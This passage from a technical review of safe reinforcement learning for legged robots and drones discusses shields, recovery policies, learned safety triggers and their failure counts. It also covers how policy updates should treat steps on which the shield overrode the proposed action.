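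Yu and colleagues prevent the flicker without a forecast by using two thresholds. For example, the protective policy might take over when their safety score falls below 0.4 and return control to the task policy only when the score rises above 0.7. To adapt to a new environment, they tune only the thresholds and leave both policies unchanged. They start with the protective policy in full control and lower the first threshold until the robot fails once, then lower the second until it fails again. On a simulated A1 with weaker motors and small steps in the floor, the combined policies earned a reward of 1,282, against 475 for a task policy trained with randomization alone. A more thorough search of the thresholds reached 1,616 but caused about ten failures per search instead of two.

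Yang and colleagues used a fixed one-second recovery on the real A1. This also prevents rapid switching between the shield and the learner policy, but it returns control to the learner policy even if that policy is about to tip the robot again.

### How much a wrong model costs

A forecast is only as good as its model, and Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss. They simplify the task to following a safe path for $W$ steps and define the cost as the total distance from that path. They also assume that the robot's true motion is linear, $s'=As+Ba$, while the model uses slightly different matrices $\hat A$ and $\hat B$. Then

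$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(\hat T)]\le\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(T)]+2^{\frac{\alpha}{2}+1}GW\,|\sigma_1(A-\hat A)|^{\alpha}\left(\frac{2}{\alpha+2}\,|\sigma_1(B-\hat B)|^{\alpha}a_{\max}^{\alpha}+\lVert s_1\rVert_2^{\alpha}\right)$$

The left side is the cost with the approximate model $\hat T$, and the first term on the right is the cost with perfect knowledge. The rest is the extra cost due to the model's errors. The symbol $\sigma_1$ is a matrix's largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch a vector, and it measures the size of an error. The largest action is $a_{\max}$, the starting state is $s_1$, and $G$ and $\alpha$ describe how sharply the motion responds to a change in the action.

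The extra cost grows in proportion to $W$ and is zero when the model is exact. As printed, the formula also gives zero extra cost when only $\hat B$, which models the effect of the robot's actions, is wrong. A controller that plans with such a model should do worse, so the formula is a better guide to trends than to amounts. It does not include the number of falls or the look-ahead $w$.

### Longer look-ahead or tighter limits

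Experiments can test what the bound does not cover. In 2022 Yang and colleagues trained the catwalk gait on a simulated Laikago with different values of $w$, and then with tighter limits on sideways speed and roll rate. Each number in the table is an average over five runs.

| Look-ahead $w$ | Limit on sideways speed and roll rate | Falls | Recovery steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
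| 5 | 0.5 | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 313 | 141,488 | 1,525 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

In the default setting, $w=10$ with a limit of 0.5, there were 335 falls in 13,600 training attempts (2.46%). Looking 5 steps (0.08 seconds) ahead did not reduce the number of falls. Looking 20 steps ahead reduced it by 63% compared with no look-ahead, a difference far larger than the spread between runs, but the recovery policy was active almost twice as long. The reward dropped from 1,517 to 1,433, but the spread between runs was about 300, so the look-ahead may not have hurt the learner policy.

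Tightening the speed limits worked less well than lengthening the look-ahead. Doubling the look-ahead from its default prevented 131 falls but added 78,000 recovery steps. Halving the default speed limits prevented 60 falls, added 130,000 recovery steps and cut the reward by more than half. The figure of 60 is uncertain because the number of falls under the strictest limits varied by 137 between runs. A catwalk needs some sideways sway, so the strictest limits plausibly lowered the reward by interrupting the gait itself.

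The simulator also had an advantage over a real floor because the robot's physics and the recovery policy, which was trained in simulation, behaved as the designers expected.

### Building the recovery policy

A recovery policy takes over in states where the learner policy is failing, so designers have to train it from those states. Yu and colleagues ran the task policy with added noise, saved the states it passed through and started the protective policy's training from them. Yang and colleagues pushed the simulated robot at random while it learned to stand still at a set height. In Recovery RL, the recovery policy instead aims to pick actions that the safety critic rates as low-risk. The critic's ratings also trigger the switch to recovery, so an error in them affects both when the recovery policy takes over and what it does.

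The recovery policy's reward needs as much care as its starting states. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that the recovery policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was still unreliable after three million training steps. Its reward included a penalty of $0.5\lVert a\rVert^2$ on large motor commands. Such a penalty makes an ordinary gait smoother, but it also discourages the short bursts of force needed to catch a falling body. The researchers attribute the unreliability to the penalty rather than to too little training, but they have not yet run the longer training needed to confirm this.

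The switch between policies can also unbalance the robot. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the robot fell in 9.5% of training attempts with a pacing gait, in which the legs on one side move together. That was almost four times the rate for the catwalk. The recovery policy used a different gait, and the sudden change made the robot wobble.

Above all, a recovery policy has to survive the move to the real robot better than the learner policy does, because the shield calls on it just when the learner policy has failed. Yu and colleagues tested this by training both policies in one simulator and running them in another with delayed commands. The hopper's learner policy stayed safe for 15% of the full episode length on average, and its recovery policy for 75%. For the two-legged walker, the figures were 17% and 97%. The recovery policies may have transferred better because standing upright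 depends less on exact masses and friction than running does. The test supports the idea but doesn't settle it for hardware, because it didn't involve a physical robot.

The conventional controller that beat a neural network at recovery on the real A1 was a *model-predictive controller*, which Yang and colleagues had tuned in simulation. It carries out only the start of each short plan and then plans again. The two controllers were fairly similar, because the neural network also acted through a model-predictive controller, by choosing gait settings such as the stepping frequency. The team tentatively attributes the result to the tuned controller having fewer adjustable parameters and therefore a smaller sim-to-real gap. A handful of settings can fit fewer of the simulator's quirks than a network with thousands of weights can. They give no figures for the comparison. Daneshmand and colleagues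 did use a neural network for recovery on the real Go2, so a learned recovery policy isn't ruled out.

A good trigger does not make up for a weak recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the robot broke a limit. They find this encouraging because the shield had detected the danger and could call a human instead, but that helps less when a robot trains alone. It is also unclear from the failure counts whether the recovery policy was too weak or took over too late.

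### A trigger from the same simulator

The most serious weakness of a learned trigger is that it shares the simulator's errors with the learner policy if its training data comes from the same simulator. For example, if a floor is more slippery than any in simulation, the learner policy may plan a step that relies on grip, and the safety critic may rate the step as safe because its training data also came from floors with more grip. The two networks are likely to be wrong together in states that the simulator models badly, which is where the robot most needs an independent check.

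Even when the critic recognizes the danger, the shield can take over too late. In the earlier example, the switch came 0.22 seconds before the collision. If the recovery took 0.2 seconds in simulation but takes 0.3 seconds on a robot whose battery voltage has dropped, it starts too late. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, argues without measurements that a policy can succeed at its task on hardware while its safety assumptions fail, and lists late interventions among the ways this can happen.

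Daneshmand and colleagues found that learning the safe region purely in simulation was often ineffective because the boundaries did not match real-world contact forces, so they kept a region designed by hand. They publish no figures for the failed attempts. In a related test, they moved a walking policy from one simulator to another. With the critic frozen, its error stayed at 0.2, but when the critic could keep learning, the error fell to 0.007. A safety critic learns from the same kind of recursion and would face the same change in physics, though this test did not use one.

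The error can also make a trigger too cautious. On the real A1, the recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps in the first training batch when triggered by Yang and colleagues' worst-case critic, compared with 6.8% when triggered by the hand-written limits. The robot did not fall in either case, so the extra caution had no visible safety benefit, and it left the learner policy only about a quarter of the steps to practice on.

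Learned safety components sometimes transfer well from simulation to real robots. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot hand that turns objects such as a knife, a lightbulb and a rubber duck toward target poses. Policies that received the object's measured pose dropped it on 0.7% to 2.3% of targets on the real robot, compared with 3.7% to 9.1% in simulation. The lower rate could mean that the filter transferred well or that the simulator made the objects too hard to hold. Either way, the gap between simulation and reality does not always make the real robot less safe.

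Designers can also try to detect where the simulator is unreliable. *SPiDR* (2025) compares the predictions of many randomized simulators and treats disagreement about the next state as a sign of danger. It uses this disagreement to train a more careful policy, and a trigger could use it to switch earlier in states where the simulators disagree. However, if all the simulators omit the same effect, they will agree with one another and still be wrong.

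Daneshmand and colleagues want to learn the safe region on the robot itself. They would not need a simulator for this step, but the examples of failure would have to come from the real robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues were able to collect such examples by deliberately steering a robot into obstacles under supervision. A quadruped would have to fall repeatedly to produce equivalent data, and the shield is there to prevent falls.

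## What does the policy learn from a step on which the shield acted?

When the shield intervenes, the reward and the next state follow from the executed action instead of the proposed one, and most learning algorithms have room for only one action in the record. Designers can deal with this mismatch in five ways:

- store the proposed action;
- store the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward;
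- end the episode when the shield intervenes;
- store the executed action;
- make the shield differentiable, so that the policy's gradient can pass through it.

### One blocked action, two opposite updates

In a simple example, a robot has a single motor command, which the learner policy draws in the current state from a normal distribution with mean $\mu=0.9$ and standard deviation $\sigma=0.2$. The shield caps commands at 0.6. The policy proposes 1.1, so the motor receives 0.6.

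Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The second factor, the *score*, points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely. For a normal distribution, the score with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. The two actions give

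$$\frac{1.1-0.9}{0.04}=+5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.6-0.9}{0.04}=-7.5$$

Suppose the step went better than expected, with an advantage of 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. If the record contains the proposed action, the mean rises from 0.9 to 0.95, further into the blocked region. If it contains the executed action, the mean falls to 0.825, toward the cap. A negative advantage reverses the direction of both changes.

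The second update looks more sensible, but it is wrong on average. The shielded robot executes exactly 0.6 whenever the policy draws anything higher, which happens on 93% of draws. Raising the mean makes that outcome slightly more likely, so the correct score for "the robot executed 0.6" has to be positive:

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\log P(a>0.6)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\middle|\,a>0.6\right]\approx+0.69$$

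The right-hand side is the average score of the blocked proposals. A draw of 1.1 gives +5 and a draw of 0.7 gives −5, so single steps are noisy, but they average to the correct value over many steps. Crediting the executed action instead gives −7.5 every time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) attribute the general result to a 2020 paper by Sébastien Gros and two co-authors, who showed that combining the advantage of the executed action with the score of the proposed one gives an unbiased gradient.

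The mismatch also makes critic errors more harmful. The score averages zero over actions sampled from the current policy, so an error that raises every advantage by the same amount cancels out. On-policy methods rely on this cancellation, but it fails for the executed commands, whose scores average about −7.6. If the critic underestimates the value of this state by 1, every advantage is 1 too high, and the update pushes the mean down hard whatever the rewards were.

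### When the proposal makes no difference

The cap in this example checks the proposed action, but the trigger that Yang and colleagues used on the A1 checks only the state. Once triggered on the real robot, the recovery policy ran for a full second whatever the learner policy proposed, so the correct score on those steps is zero. Storing the proposed action still gives a score of zero on average, but each such step adds noise to the gradient.

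Their penalty of 1 per recovery step therefore gives the learner policy no information about its proposals during the recovery, since any other proposal would have received the same penalty. It does give the policy information about the earlier actions that took the robot to the limits. Suppose an action makes the robot lean, the trigger fires five steps later, and the recovery lasts 60 steps, about a second at 0.016 seconds per step. With a discount of 0.99, the penalties lower the return that follows the leaning action by about 43. The total penalty thus depends on the handback rule as well as on the penalty per step. If the recovery policy kept control for two seconds, the same lean would be penalized more, although it would be no more dangerous.

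Yang and colleagues need some penalty because the stored reward is the one that the recovery policy earned. They trained the recovery policy in simulation to hold the body at 0.45 metres, the same height that the two-leg balancing task rewards. Without the penalty, the learner policy could score well by tipping over quickly so that the recovery policy takes over and holds the body at that height.

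### Why all blocked actions look alike

Many shields in the research literature do not switch to a recovery policy. They use *projection*, which replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action:

$$\Phi(s,a)=\arg\min_{\tilde a}\tfrac12\lVert\tilde a-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to }\tilde a\text{ being safe in }s$$

The cap at 0.6 is a one-dimensional projection. Proposals of 0.7, 1.1 and 3.0 all become 0.6, so they lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A critic trained on the proposed actions correctly learns the same value for all of them, so its estimate is flat beyond the cap.

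This hurts algorithms such as TD3 most directly, because their actor follows the critic's slope, which is zero here. A policy that samples its actions can still learn from proposals below the cap, but with a mean of 0.9 only about one sample in 15 falls there. If the mean drifts to 1.2, only one in 740 does, so if the best command were 0.4, the policy would almost never get a sample from which to learn that.

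With several motors, projection erases only part of the information about a blocked proposal. The executed action still changes if the proposal moves sideways along the boundary of the safe region, but not if it moves straight outward. A shield that switches to a recovery policy erases more, because every blocked proposal in a given state leads to the same recovery action.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated quadrotor. They fixed one state, trained a critic on random actions and then updated a policy 50 times to increase the critic's value estimate. The policy reached the best safe action without a shield, but with one it stopped outside the safe region, at an action whose nearest safe action was not the best one.

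An inaccurate critic can reduce the problem, because a neural network tends to round off the corner at the cap and leave some slope beyond it. This may be why TD3 converged without trouble in their full experiments when it stored proposed actions without a penalty. In theory, the flat region need not lower the final result, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), but a robot with an hour of battery time may not train long enough to reach that result.

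### How large should the penalty be?

A penalty can give the flat region a slope, depending on its form. Yang and colleagues subtract a constant for each intervention. The usual alternative with projection is $w\lVert a-\Phi(s,a)\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions times a weight $w$. With $w=1$ and an executed action of 0.6, the penalty is 0.25 for a proposal of 1.1 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.7.

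This comparison assumes that the reward equals the executed command, so the reward increases with the policy's command up to the cap and stays constant beyond it. The table lists how strongly each term pulls on the mean, averaged over the policy's draws.

| Average pull on the mean | Mean at 0.9 | Mean at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, upward | 0.067 | 0.001 |
| Constant penalty of 1, downward | 0.65 | 0.02 |
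| Squared-distance penalty with $w=1$, downward | 0.61 | 1.20 |

The constant penalty is nearly useless when the policy's mean is 1.2, because the shield blocks almost every sampled action and lowering the mean slightly changes little. The squared-distance penalty pushes the policy back more strongly the further it has strayed. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant penalties or none.

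Squared distance works less well with a recovery policy, because the recovery action may differ greatly from a proposal that was only slightly too risky. The distance therefore mostly measures how differently the two controllers behave.

Too large a penalty keeps the policy's mean command far below the cap. In the same example, with the noise fixed at 0.2, the mean settles at about 0.71 for $w=1$, 0.49 for $w=10$ and 0.28 for $w=100$, because exploration noise would otherwise push commands over the cap. The average executed command, which is also the average reward, falls from 0.56 at $w=1$ to 0.28 at $w=100$. A learning algorithm that can reduce its noise would lose less reward, but it would also explore less.

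Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested weights from 0.1 to 100 with PPO on a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone. The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, but the position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the ideal flight would have broken them. Their shield plans 20 steps ahead with a model of the drone and looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps a safe plan available. They stored the proposed action, which they say on-policy methods require. Each return in the table is out of 250, and every policy flew with the shield on during the test, including those trained without it.

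| Training | Return | Abruptness of commands |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 |
| No shield, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 4.7 |
| Shield, $w=0.1$ | 212.6 | 9.4 |
| Shield, $w=1$ | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| Shield, $w=10$ | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Shield, $w=100$ | 202.4 | 3.0 |

Returns rise and then fall as the weight grows, as expected, but the spread around each figure is about 14 points, so the best weight could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10. Commands become steadily smoother as the weight increases. A policy trained without the shield tends to flicker at the limits, which makes the drone jerk.

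The clearer benefits came during training. The shielded policies broke a limit on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% for the unshielded policy with the fewest violations. In a separate comparison, policies that trained behind the shield and started only from safe positions reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than ordinary training. The safe starts themselves improved convergence significantly, so the speedup is not all due to the shield. All the shielded runs in the table also used safe starts. The shield made each simulated step about five times slower.

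Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained policies in a simulator with randomized physics and flew them on a real Crazyflie drone. The maximum return on this simpler task was 375. Policies trained without a shield or penalty averaged 263.5, and those trained with only a penalty of 1 for breaking limits averaged 311.7. Policies trained with the shield averaged 314.2, 316.1 and 305.5 at penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. A well-chosen penalty alone therefore gave most of the gain. Each average comes from five flights, and no policy was trained on the physical drone, so the result concerns transfer rather than fine-tuning.

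Whether a penalty helps depends on how close the best behaviour is to the safety limits. Markgraf and colleagues trained A2C, an on-policy relative of PPO, on four simulated tasks with penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. The penalty helped substantially on a pendulum and a quadrotor, where both the task and the safety rule were to stay balanced. It helped a little with heating a building and slightly hurt navigation among obstacles, where the shortest route passes close to them. With TD3, larger weights also significantly worsened the pendulum result. A quadruped learning a catwalk resembles the navigation task more than the pendulum, since the narrow stance that earns the reward makes it less stable.

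### Ending the episode

Yang and colleagues mention that ending the episode as soon as the trigger fires can also discourage interventions. The physical robot does not have to stop, because the recovery policy steadies it and a new episode begins when that policy hands back control. The recovery steps stay out of the training data, so they add no noise to the gradient.

If an intervention ends the episode, the algorithm treats everything after it as worth zero. If the robot earns 1 point per step and the discount is 0.99, ending the episode can forfeit up to 100 points, a large penalty whose size the designer did not choose. If the robot instead loses a point per step, for example for distance from a target, ending the episode avoids a loss of up to 100 points, which gives the policy an incentive to trigger the shield. Yang and colleagues add a constant to their catwalk reward to keep it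 from going negative, which also removes this incentive.

Short episodes can also make learning harder. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ended episodes as soon as the drone broke a limit, the unshielded policies failed to converge. The shield intervenes before the drone breaks a limit, so ending an episode at any intervention, however small, would make episodes even shorter.

### Storing what the robot did

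Off-policy methods have a good reason to store the executed action: their critic learns from the reward and the next state, which result from that action whether the policy or the shield chose it. A record that pairs the executed action, 0.6, with its outcome is therefore valid data about the robot. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe this as treating the shield as an expert that the policy can learn from, just as off-policy methods can learn from recorded demonstrations. The actor is trained through the critic, so its update does not use the score of the stored action.

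The drawback is that the buffer contains no data for 1.1, so an overestimate there goes uncorrected, as with the race car's fast approach. Storing the proposed action gives the fast approach the value of the braked outcome, which removes the overestimate but leaves the plateau. A penalty is still needed to give the fast approach a lower value than voluntary braking.

A safety critic that rates actions must be trained on the action the shield executed. Suppose a command of 1.1 would have tipped the robot, but the shield executed 0.6 and the robot stayed upright. If the safety critic's training data pairs 1.1 with that outcome, the critic learns that 1.1 is safe, and the shield gradually stops blocking it. The task critic and the safety critic may therefore need to be trained on different actions from the same step.

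On-policy learning from the executed action is harder to justify, but *Failure-Aware RL* does it when fine-tuning a policy with PPO on a real Franka arm. When its model predicts a failure, the recovery policy's action replaces the proposed one in the stored record, which then goes into the ordinary PPO update. The paper describes no correction for using an action that the task policy did not sample.

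In the one-motor example, the score is then −7.5. If the recovery went better than expected, the mean moves toward the recovery action, as intended, which resembles imitation. If it went worse than expected, the update pushes the mean away from the recovery action and further above the cap. This second case is plausible, because a recovery that lifts the gripper away from a fragile object may well lose time on the task. The paper's theorem about the benefit of these replacements assumes that this doesn't happen on average, since it requires safe actions to have a higher advantage than risky ones.

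PPO limits the damage that these steps can do in one update. It weights each advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability for the stored action to the old policy's, and it ignores gains once this ratio leaves a band around 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, the ratio for the executed 0.6 reaches the edge when the mean has moved down by only about 0.025. For a recovery action five standard deviations away, a shift of 0.007 is enough. A few unusual recovery actions therefore cannot move the policy far in one update, although a consistent bias can still add up over many. The experiments do not show how much this matters, because the two ablations in *Failure-Aware RL* replace the failure predictor and the recovery policy but keep the same storage rule.

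### Passing gradients through the shield

The remaining option treats the shield as the last layer of the policy rather than part of the robot's environment. If the shield is a differentiable formula, the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposed action changes the executed one and use this to adjust the policy. The critic then needs to rate only executed actions.

Passing gradients through the shield moves the flat region without removing it. The executed command in the example is $\min(a,0.6)$, whose derivative is 0 for every blocked proposal. Markgraf and colleagues note that the gradient is certain to vanish here, whereas a critic's plateau depends on how accurate the critic is. Consistent with this, several of their TD3 runs that used this method failed to converge, and on three of the four tasks it did clearly worse than storing the proposed action.

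They tested two remedies. The first adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's training objective. It pulls a blocked proposal back to the edge of the safe region but no further, since the distance is zero there. The second, their own, adds another critic that estimates future penalties from the proposed action, and it can move the policy into the interior of the safe region. On each task, at least one of the two matched or outperformed storing proposed actions with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

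Markgraf and colleagues proved that, for algorithms like A2C, the two views produce identical updates at every step, because these algorithms use the score of the proposed action either way and their critics evaluate only states. The proof does not cover PPO or SAC, the most common algorithms in robot fine-tuning.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, combine a differentiable shield with PPO for a simulated Unitree Go2. Their safety critic estimates whether the robot will stay up over the next $H$ steps, and five copies of it vote, with more weight on the pessimistic ones. The shield requires that the safety estimate not drop too quickly from one step to the next. Near the proposed action $u^0$, this requirement is approximately a straight-line condition $a^\top u\ge c$, where $a$ is now the direction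 in which the safety estimate rises fastest. The corrected action is

$$u^\star=u^0+\frac{[c-a^\top u^0]_+}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\sigma_t^2/\lambda_s}\,a$$

The brackets with a plus sign mean "this value, or zero if it is negative", so a proposal that meets the condition passes unchanged. Otherwise the shield moves the proposal just far enough in the safer direction to meet it. $\sigma_t$ is the disagreement among the five critics, and $\lambda_s$, set to 1,000, controls how much the shield relaxes the condition when they disagree. For the cap at 0.6, with $a=-1$, $c=-0.6$ and no disagreement, the formula turns a proposal of 1.1 into 0.6.

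This takes one line to compute, whereas a general projection requires solving an optimization problem at every step. *FAITH* (2026) has the same aim but trains a neural network to imitate the projection, so its safety holds only up to the network's errors.

If $a$ and $c$ stay fixed, the derivative of the corrected action is

$$\frac{\partial u^\star}{\partial u^0}=I-\frac{a\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\sigma_t^2/\lambda_s}$$

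With little disagreement, this matrix removes any change along $a$ and keeps changes at right angles to it. The gradient therefore vanishes in the direction that matters for safety, as Markgraf and colleagues describe. To address this, Ju and colleagues add an *anticipation loss*, $\lVert\mu_\theta(s)-u^\star\rVert^2$, which pulls the policy's mean toward the corrected action. In the running example, the loss is $(0.9-0.6)^2=0.09$ and its slope is 0.6, so gradient descent moves the mean back toward the cap.

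As they describe the method, the gradient passes through the shield only in this loss, because PPO's main objective works with probabilities. By the formula above, differentiating through the shield has a modest effect. For a blocked proposal, it removes the sideways part of the pull, which comes from exploration noise, and leaves the pull toward safety unchanged. For an unblocked proposal, it removes the pull entirely. If the algorithm could not differentiate the shield, the policy would learn nearly the same thing, but with more noise.

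In simulation, the full method kept the Go2 upright more often than PPO alone or PPO with a learned one-step shield when the team added noise to the actions, pushed the robot or moved it from flat to uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps (half a second) worked best, while 50 steps made the shield too cautious. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the anticipation loss. The training data contains both the proposed and the executed action, but the paper doesn't specify which one is used in PPO's probability ratio, so the sign of the update on a blocked step is unknown.

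Ju and colleagues compared two versions of their shield, and the result is relevant to hardware. The first predicted the next state with the simulator's own physics and differentiated through that prediction. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the prediction was sometimes wrong, and the shield corrected actions that were fine. The second used a critic that rates state and action together, and it handled the pushes better because it learned from actual outcomes. They have not run either version on a physical robot, and they propose fine-tuning the safety critic on real data as future work.

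## How often do walking robots fall while learning under a shield?

The fullest record comes from the Unitree A1 that Yang and colleagues trained in 2022. The robot fell four times in 102 minutes of training, each time while learning to balance on two legs. The team's paper gives the number only as "less than five", and the exact count comes from its first author, Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*.

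### Three skills on the A1

The robot learned three skills, each with a separate policy. It earned reward for saving energy in the *efficient gait* and for placing its left and right feet close together in the *catwalk*. In *two-leg balance*, it stood on its front-right and rear-left feet and earned reward for keeping its body near a set height.

| | Efficient gait | Catwalk | Two-leg balance |
|---|---|---|---|
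| Starting policy | Untrained | Untrained | Trained in simulation |
| Training data | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Total time on the robot | 94 minutes | 87 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Falls | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Intervention rate | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 6.8% in the first batch | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end |
| Result | 34% less energy than the standard trot | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal | Up to four jumps while balancing |

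In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time, although the three training times add up to only 102 minutes. According to their project page, the 115 minutes cover two-leg balance alone and include the time the robot spent walking back to its starting point, which took between half and three quarters of its time on each task. Two-leg balance therefore had one fall for every 7 minutes of training data, or one for every 29 minutes on the robot.

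Two-leg balance is the only task that is fine-tuning in the strict sense, and the only one in which the real robot fell. Those falls don't show that fine-tuning is riskier than learning from scratch, because two-leg balance is also harder. In simulation, the robot fell in 7.19% of attempts at two-leg balance and 2.46% of attempts at the catwalk. The size of the improvement from fine-tuning is also uncertain, because the simulation-trained policy managed two jumps according to the paper but one according to the project page.

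The two runs without falls are encouraging but short. A robot that fell once every 25 minutes on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 74 minutes without a fall.

### What the intervention rates reveal

In the efficient gait, the intervention rate fell nearly to zero while the reward rose, so by the end the robot was walking almost entirely under the learner policy. In two-leg balance, however, the learner policy controlled only about 350 of the 2,000 steps in each batch at the start and 650 at the end. If its share stayed between those two values, it had control for 5 to 9 of the 28 minutes.

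The same numbers give a rough estimate of how reliable the recovery policy was. Each recovery on the real A1 lasted one second, so there were about 1,100 to 1,400 recoveries during two-leg balance. The robot fell four times, so about one recovery in 300 failed.

The recovery policy caught the robot by putting the lifted legs down and outward, with the feet 63% wider apart than usual. Yang and colleagues show on the project page that, with looser limits, the recovery policy took over too late for the feet to reach this wide stance. It isn't clear whether the four falls include any from these trials.

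A robot can avoid falls even with a high intervention rate. The A1 also got through its first catwalk batch without a fall under the worst-case safety critic, with the recovery policy in control for about three quarters of the steps.

The learner policy also had help avoiding interventions. Besides the penalty for each recovery step, Yang describes an input that indicates whether the robot is approaching the limits. Without such an input, a policy would have to infer the limits from its other measurements and the penalties.

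### A smaller change to the policy

A shield limits what a bad update can do to the robot. Daneshmand and colleagues also limit the update itself. Their system for the Go2, SLowRL, uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a method that engineers developed for fine-tuning large language models. It freezes the simulation-trained network and adds a small trainable correction to each layer:

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{\rho}\,BAx$$

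$x$ is the layer's input, $W_0$ holds the frozen weights, and $h$ is the layer's output before its nonlinear function. $A$ and $B$ are the trainable matrices, $\rho$ is their *rank*, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $B$ starts at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the policy it learned in simulation.

Daneshmand and colleagues use rank 1, so $A$ is a single row, $B$ is a single column, and $Ax$ is a single number. Each layer can learn to detect one pattern in its input and respond with one fixed pattern of changes, scaled by that number. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but its rank-1 adapter has 512. Over the whole network, the adapters reduce the number of trainable parameters by about 99%.

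The idea behind this is that the simulator teaches the robot most of the skill correctly and the real robot needs only a small, consistent correction. In a test that moved a policy from one simulator to another, rank 1 recovered the original performance first, in 75 minutes, and ranks 2, 4 and 8 did not overtake it in 230 minutes. All ranks used the same training settings, though, and higher ranks may have needed smaller steps. The test is therefore stronger evidence that rank 1 is enough for this transfer than that higher ranks are worse. Adapters in every layer also worked better than adapters in only the first and last layers.

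The low rank restricts only the directions in which a layer can change, although Daneshmand and colleagues describe it as an "intrinsic safety filter". The entries of $A$ and $B$ can still grow without limit, and the adapter does not check actions before they reach the motors. Daneshmand and colleagues' direct evidence is that the commands became smoother. During training, the average change in the action from one step to the next fell by 88.9% for the trot with the adapter and 38.9% with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. For the jump, the reductions were 35.7% and 5.7%.

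### Why the critic has to learn too

The adapters go into both the actor and the critic. When Daneshmand and colleagues froze the critic and adapted only the actor, the robot never reached a good gait in the second simulator.

PPO judges an action by whether it turned out better than the critic expected. In its simplest form, the advantage is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate of a state's value. Suppose a hard landing was worth 100 in the first simulator but is worth only 50 in the second, where the feet slip afterwards. The state before the landing is worth 80 in both, the reward is 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The correct advantage of the action that led to the landing is $1+49.5-80=-29.5$. The frozen critic still expects 100, so it computes $1+99-80=+20$, and PPO makes the hard landing more likely. A critic that keeps learning sees the poor returns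 after such landings and lowers its estimate. PPO usually combines the rewards of several steps, which weakens the effect of the critic's error but doesn't remove it.

Daneshmand and colleagues also point to the frozen critic's larger final error. They call the difference two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 29. The failed gait is better evidence, because a frozen critic cannot reduce its error.

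This appears to conflict with the arm experiments of Yin and colleagues, who kept the simulator's value function fixed and still learned quickly. Their method depends on the simulator ranking states correctly, but in the landing example the simulator wrongly ranks the landing above the state before it. Ground contact makes such errors more likely on a legged robot than on an arm pushing a puck, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the different results.

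### Where the falls in SLowRL happened

SLowRL's main safety result is a count of mechanical failures, such as falls and crashes, averaged over four training runs. Daneshmand and colleagues tested the combinations shown below.

| | Full fine-tuning | Rank-1 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | Trot 14.25, jump 69 | Not tested |
| With a shield | Trot 7.5, jump 17.5 | Trot 0, jump 2 |

The shield reduced failures under full fine-tuning by about half for the trot and three quarters for the jump. Adding the adapter removed most of the rest. But no run used the adapter without the shield, so we can't tell how much the adapter alone contributed to the results in the last column. For the jump, an unshielded adapter might have failed twice or dozens of times. The adapter's learning rate was also ten times that of full fine-tuning, because the team tuned each method separately.

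The failure counts in the text of Daneshmand and colleagues' paper do not match the table. For full fine-tuning of the jump with a shield, the text gives 27 failures and the table gives 17.5. Daneshmand and colleagues also claim a zero-failure rate for SLowRL across all runs, but the table lists an average of 2 for the jump. The text has only the letter x in place of the unshielded jump figure. These errors look like leftovers from an earlier draft. They don't change the ranking of the methods, but they leave the exact figures in doubt.

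Daneshmand and colleagues do not state whether they counted these failures on the robot or in simulation, but it was probably in simulation. They describe hardware experiments only for the jump, and those compare only SLowRL with shielded full fine-tuning. The table also includes the trot and unshielded runs, which the paper otherwise reports only for the transfer between simulators. They deliberately started from a fragile policy, which probably raised the number of failures for every method.

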